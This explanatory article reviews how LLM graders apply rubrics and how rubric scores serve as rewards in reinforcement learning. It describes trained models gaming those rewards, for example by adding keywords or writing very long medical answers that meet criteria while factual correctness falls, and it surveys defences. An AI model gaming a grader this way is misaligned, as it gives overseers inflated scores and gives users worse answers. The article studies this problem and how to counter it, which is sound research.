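Zhang and colleagues examined the disagreements and concluded that most came from different readings of the rules, not from oversights. In one case, a parent asked for a home science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the chatbot wrote one. o3 accepted the reply because it contained nothing false. Claude rejected it because leaving out well-established theories conflicted with the rule on factual accuracy. Choosing between these verdicts requires deciding whether an omission can break a rule about accuracy. In another case, a chatbot explained how a bank might assess loans. o3 faulted the reply for not stating that the chatbot was not a licensed adviser, while Claude judged the example's educational purpose sufficient.

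The rules can also conflict. One tells the chatbot to assume that users have good intentions, while others restrict dangerous information. If a request could come from either a researcher or a criminal, the chatbot may break a rule however it responds.

The researchers generated their requests to force such choices, so graders would probably agree more often on ordinary conversations. All three graders were models, and the study doesn't show how often people would disagree. Still, the disputed cases are useful to whoever writes the rules, because each one can become a worked example in the next version. A rule such as "a curriculum may leave out a topic if the reply states what is missing" would settle the home curriculum case, but not other cases the rule writers hadn't foreseen.

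### When the score becomes a reward

Companies also use graders in training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to a prompt, a grader scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The grader's mistakes can therefore change what the model writes. Suppose a grader sometimes credits a summary with comparing the drug and the placebo merely because the word "placebo" appears. In an ordinary test, this affects the few summaries that contain the word without the comparison. In training, the model will tend to write more such summaries, because including the word raises the score and is easier than making a correct comparison. Researchers call this *reward hacking*.

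Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model in this way on questions in medicine and science. A stronger model turned a reference answer to each question into a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria, and GPT-4o-mini graded the trained model's answers against the rubric. Giving the grader the whole rubric and asking for one mark from 1 to 10 worked better than adding up the points for each criterion. Compared with training on marks given without a rubric, the single-mark method raised scores by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions.

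The smaller gain is the better evidence, because multiple-choice questions have fixed answers. GPT-4o-mini both supplied the training rewards and graded the HealthBench replies, so some of the 31% gain could come from learning to score well with that grader. The rubrics also did little to discourage mistakes. Removing all the criteria about errors to avoid left the HealthBench score unchanged at 37.2%, and the researchers suggest it is hard to anticipate which errors a model will make.

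### Meeting the criteria with worse answers

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) separates the grader's mistakes from gaps in the rubric. To find the grader's mistakes, three stronger models checked each criterion that the grader newly credited a trained model with meeting. With GPT-4o-mini as the grader on medical questions, all three checking models rejected 39% of the new credits early in training and 65% by the end. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the grader, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. In roughly equal numbers, the wrong credits came from accepting part of a criterion with several parts, treating something the answer only implied as stated, or accepting a related but different point. All three errors could happen with the trial rubric. For example, a grader might accept the drug's dizziness rate alone when the criterion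 asks for both rates.

Even with the better grader, rubric scores disagreed with overall judgments. The three strong models preferred the trained model's medical answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when they judged without it. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the rubric points were for including something and only 9% for avoiding something, so a longer answer could gain points while losing few for its extra errors. This explanation fits the data, but the researchers didn't test it by changing the balance of the points. They also trained each version only once, and no person compared the final answers.

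*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes more of the problem to adding up points. Training a 4-billion-parameter model raised its score on HealthBench's specific criteria from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on the physicians' general criteria, which the training had not used, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Told "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case, one of which was not to bury the advice to seek care in a long text. Cutting the answers by 42% didn't restore the score, so length was not the whole explanation.

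The proposed remedy is to group the criteria and give points only if an answer meets every criterion in a group. Suppose a model's summaries of a trial mention the placebo 90% of the time, dizziness 50% and the kidney warning 10%, independently of one another, and the three are worth the same number of points.

| Improvement | Gain if points add up | Gain if all three must hold |
|---|---|---|
| Dizziness, from 50% to 100% | 17 points out of 100 | 4.5 points |
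| Kidney warning, from 10% to 60% | 17 points | 22.5 points |

Grouping therefore means that improving the neglected criterion raises the score most. Each group also has a *failure clause*, which cancels its points if, for example, the answer delays urgent care. With both changes, the score on the physicians' criteria rose from 26.0 to 36.8, and the score on the specific criteria rose to 35.0. The untrained model still scored much higher on the physicians' criteria, at 54.1, although it met fewer of the specific criteria. Asking the grader for one overall score on the original list recovered about as much of the loss on the physicians' criteria.

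### Other defences

Several other defences change the rubric or the training. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faults in a rubric before training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out randomly chosen criteria at every step, so that the rubric varies during training. *MetaRubric* (2026) uses the model's errors to revise and reweight criteria during training, while keeping the original rubric's requirements.

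Stopping training early can also help. In the run with the weak grader, Mahmoud and colleagues found that the HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the training reward kept rising. They propose a warning sign that needs no second grader. The model writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and the researchers measure how much less probable those answers are when the rubric is removed. The gap shrinks while the model is learning the rubric's criteria. In all their runs, it was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the stronger graders' score.

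Most tests of these defences depend on a stronger model to detect gaming. *Rubric Dropout* measures gaming as the gap between the scores of the training grader and a stronger grader from another family, and acknowledges that the stronger grader is not ground truth. If both graders give credit for the same empty phrases, the gap stays small while the answers get worse. Models can also disagree about which answers are better. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two models compared science answers without a rubric. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model's answers about 1% of the time, and GPT-5.6 Luna about 90%. On writing tasks, both almost always preferred the trained model's answers, so gaming a rubric doesn't do the same damage in every subject.

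Repeatedly revising a prompt until its summaries score well on a rubric can cause the same problem, even if no model is trained. Holding back a few criteria for a final check helps.
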